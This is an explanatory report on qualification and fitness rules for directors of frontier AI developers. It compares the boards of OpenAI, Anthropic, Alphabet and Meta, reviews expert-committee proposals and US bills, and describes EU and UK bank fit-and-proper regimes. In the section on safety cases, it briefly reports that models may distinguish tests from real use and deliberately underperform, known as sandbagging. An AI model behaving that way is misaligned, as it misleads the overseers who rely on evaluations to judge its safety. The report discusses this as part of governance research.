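# Fitness and expertise requirements for directors of frontier AI developers

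## Who sits on the boards of frontier AI developers, and what does the law now ask of them?

Fitness and expertise requirements are rules about who may serve as a company director. Some specify the knowledge or experience a director must have. Others let an outside body, usually a regulator, approve or reject candidates. Banks in Europe and Britain have worked under such rules for years, and nuclear operators face a version of them. Some proposals would extend these requirements to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and xAI. The directors who can overrule these companies' chief executives come mostly from technology and finance, and few have worked on the dangers of AI.

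### What a board does

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They usually elect a board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions (such as a merger or a new issue of shares) and monitors management. Managers work full time running the business, while most directors have a main job elsewhere, or have retired from one, and meet a handful of times a year. The chief executive nearly always has a board seat too.

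An independent director is a board member who is not an employee or manager and has no tie that seems likely to bias them. Someone with no salary or contract at stake is thought to find it easier to say no to the chief executive. Independence concerns only these ties, so an independent director may know nothing about what the company makes. Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees, which are small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as the accounts, executive pay or the search for new directors. OpenAI has a rarer kind, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety across the organisation.

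OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and their directors have two main duties under Delaware law. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves as well as they reasonably can before a decision and then consider it properly. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only when directors were grossly negligent, not merely because a decision turned out badly. In the best-known case that directors lost, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board had approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. The directors cited their long business experience in their defence, but the court still ruled against them because they had found out so little before deciding.

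The duty of care requires directors to make informed judgements, but not to be experts. Delaware's statute lets them rely in good faith on officers and outside experts whom the company has chosen with reasonable care. The only qualification the statute sets is that a director must be a human being, though a company's charter or bylaws may set further qualifications. Someone who cannot explain how a language model learns may therefore lawfully sit on the board of a company that trains such models, provided they seek advice from people who can and weigh it.

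Such duties are also enforced late, if at all. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of companies that adopt AI rather than build it, describes the related duty to act in a company's best interests as flexible enough for new technology but rarely enforced. In a fit-and-proper assessment, by contrast, a firm or its supervisor checks that a person is competent and honest enough for a senior post, often before they take it up. Bank supervisors routinely use these assessments, but nobody yet applies them to the directors of AI developers as such.

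### The boards in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoints all of its directors. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors: the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven people OpenAI counts as independent. Bret Taylor, the chair, was co-chief executive of Salesforce and now runs an AI start-up, Sierra, according to Inside Philanthropy. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a cancer doctor who developed drugs at Genentech and later led the Gates Foundation. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, headed the National Security Agency. Adebayo Ogunlesi founded a large infrastructure investment firm, according to OpenAI's announcement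 of his appointment. Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive. Only Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, came from AI safety research. OpenAI cited his work on alignment and on how well models hold up under attack or unusual inputs.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the custody bank BNY, to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, read the appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing, which seems right. In September the Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. The Foundation now has eleven directors, if nobody has left.

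Kolter and Christiano may attend meetings of the Group's board as observers, but neither has a vote. The board of the company that trains the models therefore has no voting member from AI safety research, although the Foundation's SSC has authority to halt a release. The number of experts "on OpenAI's board" depends on whether one counts the Foundation's board or the Group's.

The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on the basis of a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025, which limits how far the two boards may overlap. The chair of the SSC must sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. Within a year, by late October 2026, at least one more "current" Foundation director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano serves only on that board, but he was not a director when the parties signed,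 so on a literal reading of "current" another Foundation director has to give up a Group seat. The Group has eight directors if someone has done so and nine if not. Either way, most of the people who can appoint the Group's directors are Group directors themselves.

Anthropic is also a PBC, with a single board of seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, set out who elected whom as of 7 October 2026:

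- Common shareholders elect two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president Daniela Amodei.
- Investors with preferred shares elect one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four. It has chosen Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who also worked in the White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the physician who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat is vacant.

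Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, held that fourth seat until he resigned in May. The trust's directors have a majority when all four of their seats are filled. With one vacant, they hold three of six seats, so a vote can tie, and loops reports that the chief executive breaks ties.

Both Amodeis worked on AI safety before founding Anthropic. Dario co-wrote a widely cited 2016 paper on safety problems in machine learning, and Daniela led safety and policy teams at OpenAI. They are also the managers the board is meant to oversee. None of the four outside directors has a comparable background, and the trust seems to have looked for other qualities. According to Anthropic, the trust's chair, Buddy Shah, praised Hastings's leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's social challenges when the trust picked him in 2025. In Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's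 appointment, Daniela Amodei welcomed him as someone who had brought more than 35 new medicines through one of the most heavily regulated industries.

Anthropic does mention safety expertise, but for the trust above its board. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the trust as a body of people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees that month: Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Stubbs. None of the four made a career in AI safety. One trustee seat was vacant.

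Alphabet and Meta had conventional large-company boards when their shareholders last voted in 2025. Alphabet's ten directors included its two founders, the computer scientist John Hennessy, the Nobel laureate chemist Frances Arnold and a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve. Meta's fifteen included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Those lists are more than a year old, and at least one of Meta's fifteen has since left. xAI is something of an exception because it belongs to SpaceX, whose board has experience managing a hazardous technology. Elon Musk and Gwynne Shotwell, the executives who built SpaceX's rocket business, both sit on that board, though neither is independent.

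How many of the other directors have managed risk in a hazardous industry depends on which industries count. None at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have done so in nuclear power, aviation or chemicals. Liddell is a director of a fusion energy company, as Anthropic mentioned when it appointed him, but that role does not involve managing a plant. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, where the risk was mainly financial. The drug industry has a better claim to count, because a drug can kill people and its maker has to satisfy a regulator about safety before selling it, which is fairly close to the decision an AI developer faces before a release. If it counts, Desmond-Hellmann and Narasimhan both qualify.

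| Board | Directors | Main backgrounds | Have worked on AI safety | Have managed risk in a hazardous industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 (September 2026) | Technology, finance, law, medicine, military | 2 (Kolter, Christiano) | 1, if medicines count |
| OpenAI Group | 9, or 8 if one has moved to the Foundation alone (October 2026) | As above, without the two safety researchers | 0 | At most 1, if medicines count |
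| Anthropic | 6, with 1 seat vacant (October 2026) | Technology, venture capital, medicines | 2 (both executives) | 1, if medicines count |
| Alphabet | 10 (mid-2025) | Technology, finance, academic science | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 15 (mid-2025) | Technology, investment, finance, government | 0 | 0 |

### What binds these companies now

The California memorandum is the most specific instrument that applies to any of these boards, and its terms on directors are about independence. It requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The Group's own board decides whether a director qualifies, including, for instance, whether it matters that Taylor runs another AI company. This is close to ordinary practice. Nasdaq also leaves the final decision to a company's board,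 but unlike the memorandum it adds fixed disqualifications, such as having worked for the company in the past three years.

The Group must also have three committees made up solely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training covers their legal duties to each board, including the duty to put the mission ahead of private interests, but it does not cover AI.

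No clause sets an expertise test for directors. The memorandum names Kolter as the SSC's chair at the time of the restructuring but does not require his successor to know anything about AI safety. The California Attorney General's office may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to help it review certain large transactions, such as a change of control. The commitments have some legal force because a San Francisco court hears disputes and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the same restructuring and issued her own statement of no objection, which also appears to add no expertise test.

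Stock exchanges come closer to requiring expertise, but in finance. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an independent audit committee. Every member of that committee must be able to understand financial statements, and at least one must have experience in finance or accounting. Neither exchange requires directors to have expertise in technical safety. SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, points out that the listing rules do not address charters that put another goal ahead of shareholder returns.

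Nasdaq treats a business as a "controlled company" if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. It exempts such companies from the independent-majority rule, but still requires an independent audit committee. Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq and describes itself as a controlled company. The trust will elect most of the board, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors. Anthropic may well keep an independent majority anyway, but Nasdaq will not require one. OpenAI had not listed its shares when Dina wrote in July 2026, and was considering an offering as early as 2027. Until it lists, the exchanges' rules do not apply to it, and its promise of an independent majority rests on the memorandum.

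## What qualification rules have been proposed for directors of AI developers?

Few people have proposed qualification rules for directors of AI companies, and only one published proposal seems to put such a rule into company law. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) would require AI start-ups to have a board committee made up entirely of AI safety experts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a more powerful board of experts, but for a project run by the US government, not for a company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks.) In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that leading AI companies vet their "key personnel", but he did not say whether that includes directors.

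| Proposal | Who it covers | Competence required | Who checks | If someone falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Nguyen | AI start-ups | All three members of a new board committee must be AI safety experts | Nobody named | Not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | The board of a US government AGI project | Ability to assess the evidence that a model is safe, and specific knowledge of catastrophic AI risks | The President and the Senate | The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee |
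| Hassabis | "Key personnel" at leading AI companies | Not stated | Presumably the company | Nothing, since adoption is voluntary |

### A committee of safety experts

Law professors Fan and Nguyen begin with the fight over OpenAI's leadership in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signatories told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Altman returned within the week, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Six months later, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, resigned. Fan and Nguyen conclude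 from the departures of safety staff that the nonprofit's control of the company was not working.

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law so that every AI start-up must have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors. All three would have to be AI safety experts, from universities, AI labs or elsewhere in the private sector. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold managers to the framework. They accept that this would cost start-ups money but think the danger justifies it.

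Fan and Nguyen model their committee on the audit committee of a listed company, but they would require every member to have expertise, while an audit committee needs only one member with a financial background. They also say that federal securities regulation requires listed companies to have standing committees. The regulation they cite mostly requires companies to disclose which committees they have and whether the audit committee includes a financial expert. Most of the requirements to have independent committees come from the exchanges' listing rules. The precedent for requiring an expert committee by statute is therefore somewhat weaker than they suggest.

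The proposal is also vague about enforcement. Fan and Nguyen do not define an AI safety expert or say who would check that committee members qualify. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for American start-up investors, might publish a list of researchers who would like to serve, but researchers could presumably join it without passing any test. The association also represents the investors whose companies these committees would oversee. Fan and Nguyen do not say what would happen to a company that appoints people who are not experts. Corporate law relies mostly on shareholders to sue, and shareholders may not mind a lenient committee.

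A company could also avoid the rule by incorporating in a state without it, because American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's board. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. If only Delaware adopted the rule, it would bind OpenAI and Anthropic for as long as they stayed incorporated there. The proposal also seems to exclude Alphabet and Meta, because they are not start-ups.

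None of the current boards would pass. The OpenAI Foundation comes closest, with two safety researchers where the committee would need three.

The 2023 crisis is weak support for the committee, though. The directors whom the staff called incompetent knew more about AI risk than most of their successors. Helen Toner worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University research centre, and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the two leaders of Superalignment. The staff were angry about how the board had handled the dismissal and damaged the company, and it is not obvious that three safety researchers would have handled the dismissal better. The resignations of 2024 support the proposal a little more. Fan and Nguyen report that safety staff left because they believed OpenAI had repeatedly failed to address their concerns, and directors who understood those concerns might have taken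 them up.

### A board that can judge a safety case

The more persuasive argument for expert directors concerns the decisions a board may have to make. Before a developer releases a powerful model or uses it internally, its staff may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. These staff report to the chief executive, who usually has commercial reasons to go ahead. Directors who cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one have to trust the managers they should be overseeing. Independence does not solve this, because a director with no financial ties may still be unable to tell whether a test was any good.

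If managers reported that a new model had failed a test of whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon, a lay director would take this as good news. A director who knows the field would ask whether the testers had first retrained the model to bring out its full ability, as an attacker with a stolen copy might, and whether the model could tell the test from real use. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can learn to make that distinction, and warns that a model might then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

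Directors of AI companies also have no agreed numerical standard for judging a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. None of the twelve put figures on both the probability and the severity of the harm it would accept. Many set their limits with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Such loose standards leave a great deal to the judgement of whoever applies them.

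Hastings-Woodhouse considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI, without saying how likely or desirable that is. She would put a civilian-led board of technical experts over the project. The project's teams would have to present a safety case at several points, such as before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it access to more systems or data. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each case before the project could continue, and an act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the project to have to pause.

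Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, board members would need specific knowledge of how AI might cause a catastrophe through loss of control or serious misuse. She would look for them at independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and among people who test defence technology. She warns that having published machine learning research does not prove that someone can judge these risks. The President could nominate board members and the Senate confirm them, as happens for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

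She also wants the experts to have votes. As an example to avoid, she gives the Interim Committee, which advised the President on nuclear matters in 1945, including the use of the atomic bomb. Four physicists advised the committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. OpenAI's arrangement looks a little similar, since its two safety researchers have no vote on the Group's board, but their seats on the SSC give them more power than the physicists had.

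The history of the Interim Committee is fairly weak evidence for giving experts a vote. The four physicists supported using the bomb against Japan, so giving them votes would probably not have changed the decision. Many other scientists on the Manhattan Project opposed using it. A rule that reserves seats for experts does not determine which experts get them, and on a disputed question that choice may matter more than whether they can vote.

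A company would find the appointment procedure hard to copy, because shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust choose the directors, and none of them answers to the Senate. The argument about safety cases applies equally well to a company, perhaps better, since its managers have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Expertise would make a board less dependent on managers, but not independent of them. Directors do not run the tests themselves, and Fan and Nguyen expect even their committee of experts to rely on in-house and outside specialists. A lay board could also reduce its dependence by getting a second opinion from an auditor who does not answer to management. It would still have to decide whom to believe when the auditor and the managers disagreed, and a director who could follow the dispute would probably be most useful then.

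### Laws and bills

Hassabis makes the least demanding proposal, listing the vetting of key personnel among the "best practices" he would encourage companies to adopt under a new standards body. Vetting comes straight after strong cybersecurity in his list, so he may mean background checks on people who could steal a model rather than a test of competence. He expects companies will eventually have to pass the body's tests before releasing a model in the United States, but he does not propose to make the vetting compulsory.

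Legislators have mostly not set rules on what directors must know. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Under the code, they should also make the board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. The code appears to set no knowledge requirements for the members of either body.

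California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do not appear to contain qualification rules for directors. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. The other two address similar subjects.

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 with Lori Trahan and others, would require expertise of auditors rather than directors. It would cover developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and took in more than $50 million in revenue. They would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The auditor would need to show competence for the job, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

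The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. Applicants for a licence would have to describe their assessors' technical qualifications, and expert panels could advise the official who grants licences. A verifier would lose its licence if it broke its obligations or its methods became obsolete.

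The bill creates a qualification regime for the people who inspect an AI company, with a standard of competence, someone to check it and a penalty for falling short. It sets no such requirements for the company's directors. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan covers all nine sections of the July text and mentions neither boards nor directors.

A verifier might still consider the board's expertise indirectly, because it would have to assess the company's "governance policies and practices". It could reasonably conclude that a board with nobody who understands the risks is a weakness, and report this to the company and the Commerce Department, but the bill does not appear to require it to examine the board's expertise. The annual auditor would also assess whether the company had given authority to the "senior personnel" who carry out the safety framework,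 but that term seems to refer to managers rather than directors.

The July text of Trahan's bill would have stopped states from setting their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office did not list board composition among the subjects closed to states, so a state could probably still have adopted Fan and Nguyen's committee proposal. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

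Hashim and colleagues compare that revision with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three appears to set qualifications for directors.

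The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act could still add a rule on directors. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and government oversight in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Outside inspection is clearly a more popular idea than a rule on directors, though. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

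Stelling and colleagues do not score directors' knowledge either. One of their 65 criteria is whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on it, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. Companies earn credit for having such a committee, or at least an active board, regardless of who the members are or what they know about AI.

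Stelling and colleagues do assess expertise below board level. They ask whether the body that advises managers on risk has "sufficient risk expertise", and whether the company has people with such expertise who can challenge managers' decisions. The board criterion makes up only about 2.5% of a company's overall score. A developer could raise its score slightly by setting up a board committee, but choosing members who understand the risks would not improve its score on that criterion.

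## How do EU and UK supervisors approve bank directors, and does it work?

Bank supervisors already set a standard for directors, check candidates against it and can keep people off the board, all of which the AI proposals leave vague. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has decided who may sit on the boards of the euro area's largest banks (now about 113). British regulators approve the people in the most important board roles and leave banks to assess the other directors. The ECB rarely rejects candidates openly, and nobody seems to have shown that either regime makes banks safer.

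### One candidate at the ECB

Suppose a large bank in the euro area wants to appoint a retired software executive as its non-executive chair, who leads the board but doesn't run the business. She managed big teams for fifteen years but has never worked in finance.

Under the ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), banks are primarily responsible for choosing suitable directors, so a bank first assesses a candidate itself and sends its assessment to the supervisors. It attaches her CV, her criminal record and a long questionnaire about her career, her finances and any investigations involving her. She also signs a declaration, set out in the ECB's *Fit and proper questionnaire* (2021), that she understands she may lose the approval if her answers are false or incomplete. The bank must disclose all her conflicts of interest, even those it considers trivial, and explain how it will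 manage the serious ones.

The ECB then judges her on five criteria from EU law: her experience, her reputation, her conflicts of interest and independence of mind, the time she can give to the job, and whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs, which is called collective suitability. The ECB applies each country's own version of the EU rules, so the details vary.

For experience, the ECB starts with a count of years:

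| Role | Experience the ECB normally presumes to be enough |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 10 years in banking or financial services, a significant part of it in senior management |
| Other executive director | 5 years in senior management in banking or financial services |
| Non-executive chair | 10 years of relevant experience, a significant part of it in senior management, plus significant theoretical knowledge of banking or a similar field |
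| Other non-executive director | 3 years of relevant experience in high-level management, including theoretical knowledge of banking; administrative or academic posts may count |

The experience must also be recent, which the ECB takes to mean no more than two years old. A candidate who misses a threshold can still pass if the bank gives a good enough reason. The software executive's years in management might count as relevant, since the ECB accepts a broader range of experience from non-executives, but she knows no banking theory. The bank could promise to train her. It could also argue that the other directors know enough about banking, or that it badly needs a director who understands IT. Every director must have basic knowledge of subjects such as risk management, accounting and banking regulation, but she may learn these after she starts.

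The ECB presumes that a candidate has a good reputation unless it finds objective evidence against her. It applies the same standard at every bank. Criminal proceedings usually weigh most, and the ECB takes a prosecution into account even before the verdict. It normally disregards a decision after five years if no prison sentence was involved. When a company she worked for has broken the law, the ECB looks at her role, including whether she was in charge of the division concerned and failed to act.

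The rules on conflicts of interest rely more on fixed thresholds. The ECB treats a candidate's conflict as material in principle if she owes the bank more than €200,000, excluding a private mortgage, or owns more than 1% of it. It also presumes a conflict if she has had business ties in the past two years with the bank or with its clients, suppliers or competitors, though the importance of those ties depends on how much money is involved. A conflict rules her out only if it poses a material risk that the bank cannot manage. OpenAI's Group board judges the independence of its chair, Bret Taylor, itself, whereas the ECB would hear a bank's view of its chair and then reach its own.

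The ECB must normally interview a new chief executive or chair at a bank of this size. The panel would ask the software executive what she thinks the bank's main risks are and how she would deal with them, and would test whether she can interpret its financial information. If doubts remain, the ECB may hold a second interview to examine the facts behind them. Interviews are optional for other directors, so the ECB may approve an ordinary non-executive based on documents alone.

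The ECB can then reject her, approve her outright, or approve her with a recommendation, an obligation or a condition. A recommendation is the mildest of the three. An obligation might require the bank to report on a pending lawsuit, and failing to meet it does not automatically end her approval. A condition is more serious, because the approval lapses if she or the bank fails to meet it. For instance, the ECB might give her six months to complete a course in banking. It may impose a condition only where it could otherwise have refused her and the shortcoming is easy to fix. Before refusing her, it must give her and the bank at least two weeks to respond.

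A draft decision goes to the ECB's Supervisory Board and then to its Governing Council, and is adopted unless the Council objects. But many cases are decided at a lower level. According to the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), its senior managers now take more than half of all supervisory decisions.

Countries differ on whether a new director can start work before the supervisor decides. Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann's *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment* distinguishes countries that assess directors before they take up the post from those that do so afterwards. Supervisors in the first group can stop a bad appointment, while those in the second have to remove a sitting director or make the bank do it, which is presumably much harder.

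The ECB can reassess and remove directors after approving them, and banks must report new facts that bear on a director's suitability. But the ECB found that banks reported few such facts in 2021, and that most came to light in other ways. Relying on banks to report is a weak point, because a bank that reports bad news about its chair risks trouble for both itself and the chair.

### Can a supervisor test independence of mind?

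Independence of mind is a director's ability to form and defend their own judgement. Under EU guidelines, which the ECB follows, it consists of the courage to challenge other directors' proposals and the ability to question the executives and resist groupthink. Under the guidelines, a director should also have no conflict of interest serious enough to impair that independence.

Every bank director, including the chief executive, must pass this test of independence of mind. National laws separately require some non-executives, but not all directors, to be formally independent, meaning free of ties. A former executive who owns shares in the bank might still have independence of mind, while an outsider with no ties might never disagree with anyone. The California memorandum on OpenAI covers only ties, so it would not screen out that outsider.

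Independence of mind is very hard to test in advance. The ECB concedes in a footnote to its Guide that this quality shows mainly once someone is in the job. An interview panel can press a candidate to see whether she gives way, but standing up to a few polite supervisors is rather different from opposing a chief executive whom the rest of the board admires.

In practice, supervisors seem to rely on things they can document. The ECB's most common concerns in 2025 were about time, experience and conflicts of interest, all of which can be recorded on a form. New draft standards would require large banks to record whether each candidate can discuss strategy critically, challenge decisions and ask probing questions, but a bank that has already chosen its candidate will presumably say that the candidate can.

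### How many candidates fail

In 2025 banks sent the ECB 1,672 cases to assess. About two-thirds concerned non-executive directors, a quarter concerned executives, and most of the rest concerned senior staff below the board. The number had been as high as 2,967 in 2019. It fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, mainly because Italy stopped requiring a new assessment for most reappointed directors.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
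|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,557 | 1,672 |
| Average time to a decision | 97 days | 113 days |
| Decisions with something attached | 14.5% | 9.15% |
| Conditions | 55 | 27 |
| Obligations | 151 | 122 |
| Recommendations | 20 | 4 |

Banks withdrew 30 candidates in 2025 after the ECB raised serious doubts, a little under 2% of cases. The ECB does not report the number of formal refusals alongside these figures, but there are probably very few. Banks tend to withdraw an application when they learn it will be refused, which avoids a public rejection. Withdrawals are therefore a better measure than refusals of how many people the ECB keeps out.

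The 2% figure is hard to interpret because two different explanations would produce the same counts. Banks may screen out weak candidates because they know the ECB will check, in which case most of the regime's effect comes before any application arrives. Or the ECB may approve nearly everyone because its standards are easy to meet.

The ECB had concerns in about 41% of its 2025 assessments but attached a formal measure to only 9% of decisions, so roughly three-quarters of the cases with concerns ended without one. Supervisors may have settled many of these by talking to the bank. The number of conditions halved in a year, but it is unclear from the figures whether candidates improved or the ECB became more lenient.

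*Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (Buch and Donnery, 2025), by two senior ECB supervisors, reports that these assessments make up about half of all the ECB's supervisory decisions. Buch and Donnery credit digital tools and a simpler procedure with cutting the average time from 109 days in 2023 to 97 in 2024. The average then rose to 113 days in 2025, within the four-month limit in the EU guidelines but longer than in 2023. A company can manage while it waits that long for a chair, but one that has just lost most of its board, as OpenAI did in November 2023, would need some emergency arrangement. The draft EU guidelines would let a bank install a replacement first and have the assessment completed afterwards if a sudden departure left too few people to direct the business.

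### The 2024 directive and the 2026 guidelines

In 2024 the EU revised its Capital Requirements Directive, the law behind these assessments. The changes, which mostly affect large banks, began to apply in January 2026. Supervisors must now assess a large bank's finance chief and the heads of its internal control functions, such as risk management and internal audit, even if they are not on the board.

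The directive also narrows the gap between countries that check directors before appointment and those that check them after. In the second group, a large bank must now apply at least 30 working days before a new executive director or chair starts. If the supervisor has doubts, it must discuss them with the bank. Other non-executives can still start before they are checked.

In February 2026 two EU agencies, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), published draft guidelines on how to apply these rules. The EBA (2026) also proposed standard minimum content for the questionnaire, the CV and the bank's own assessment, so that large banks across the EU would submit comparable documents. The consultations closed in late May, but there is no final text yet. *Consultation Papers on the suitability package* (Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov,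 2026) gives the EBA's target publication date as the end of February 2027.

According to Huertas and colleagues, the draft would require banks to train their directors in how the bank uses AI, and would require boards to collectively understand the bank's obligations under the EU's AI Act. The EU would then expect the directors of a bank that uses a frontier model to learn about AI, but would not expect the same of the directors of the company that trained the model.

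Banks dislike much of the draft. In *EBF comments to the ESMA/EBA draft joint GLs* (2026), the European Banking Federation, the industry's lobby group, complains that the agencies promised simplification but added several obligations and removed none. It thinks the detailed rules on directors' time amount to making them clock in, and that long lists of criteria encourage box-ticking. It also warns, without giving figures, that the rules will make it harder to recruit people from varied backgrounds.

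The draft favours a three-year gap before a bank's former chief executive becomes a non-executive director there, because a new chair may find it awkward to criticise decisions they made in their old job. The Federation objects that the directive contains no such rule, and that a former executive can have independence of mind even though they may not count as formally independent. This distinction is correct by definition, but if supervisors cannot observe independence of mind before an appointment, a fixed gap may be the best available substitute, even though it will exclude some people who would have been good chairs.

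The complaint about repeated paperwork is the easiest to accept, because the ECB largely agrees with it. Buch and Donnery noted that in about one in ten cases in 2024 and 2025, the ECB had already approved the director for the same job at the same bank. In July 2026 the ECB suggested that supervisors could reuse what they already know about such directors.

The ECB has also been giving its own guidance less weight. After a review in June 2026, it stressed that its guides are not binding and that departing from one should not by itself lead to supervisory action (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026, *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*). It dropped 39 publications or marked them for replacement, but kept the fit-and-proper Guide. The Guide's thresholds for years of experience therefore remain as a starting point, and banks may argue for departing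 from them.

### Britain approves fewer directors

Two British regulators share responsibility for approving bank directors. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers and behave in markets. Since 2016 both have worked under the Senior Managers Regime, which replaced a system that required approval for every director.

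A UK bank currently needs approval before someone becomes chief executive, finance chief, chief risk officer or any other executive director. It also needs approval for the chair, the senior independent director and the chairs of the risk, audit, pay and nominations committees. For other non-executives, the bank must satisfy itself that the person is fit and proper and notify the PRA, but it does not need approval. If OpenAI were a British bank, the regulators would vet Sam Altman, Bret Taylor and probably Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the company would assess most of the other directors itself.

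The British regime puts more weight on what happens after an appointment. Approval matters partly because it establishes what each senior manager is responsible for, which is set out in a written statement. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise that manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

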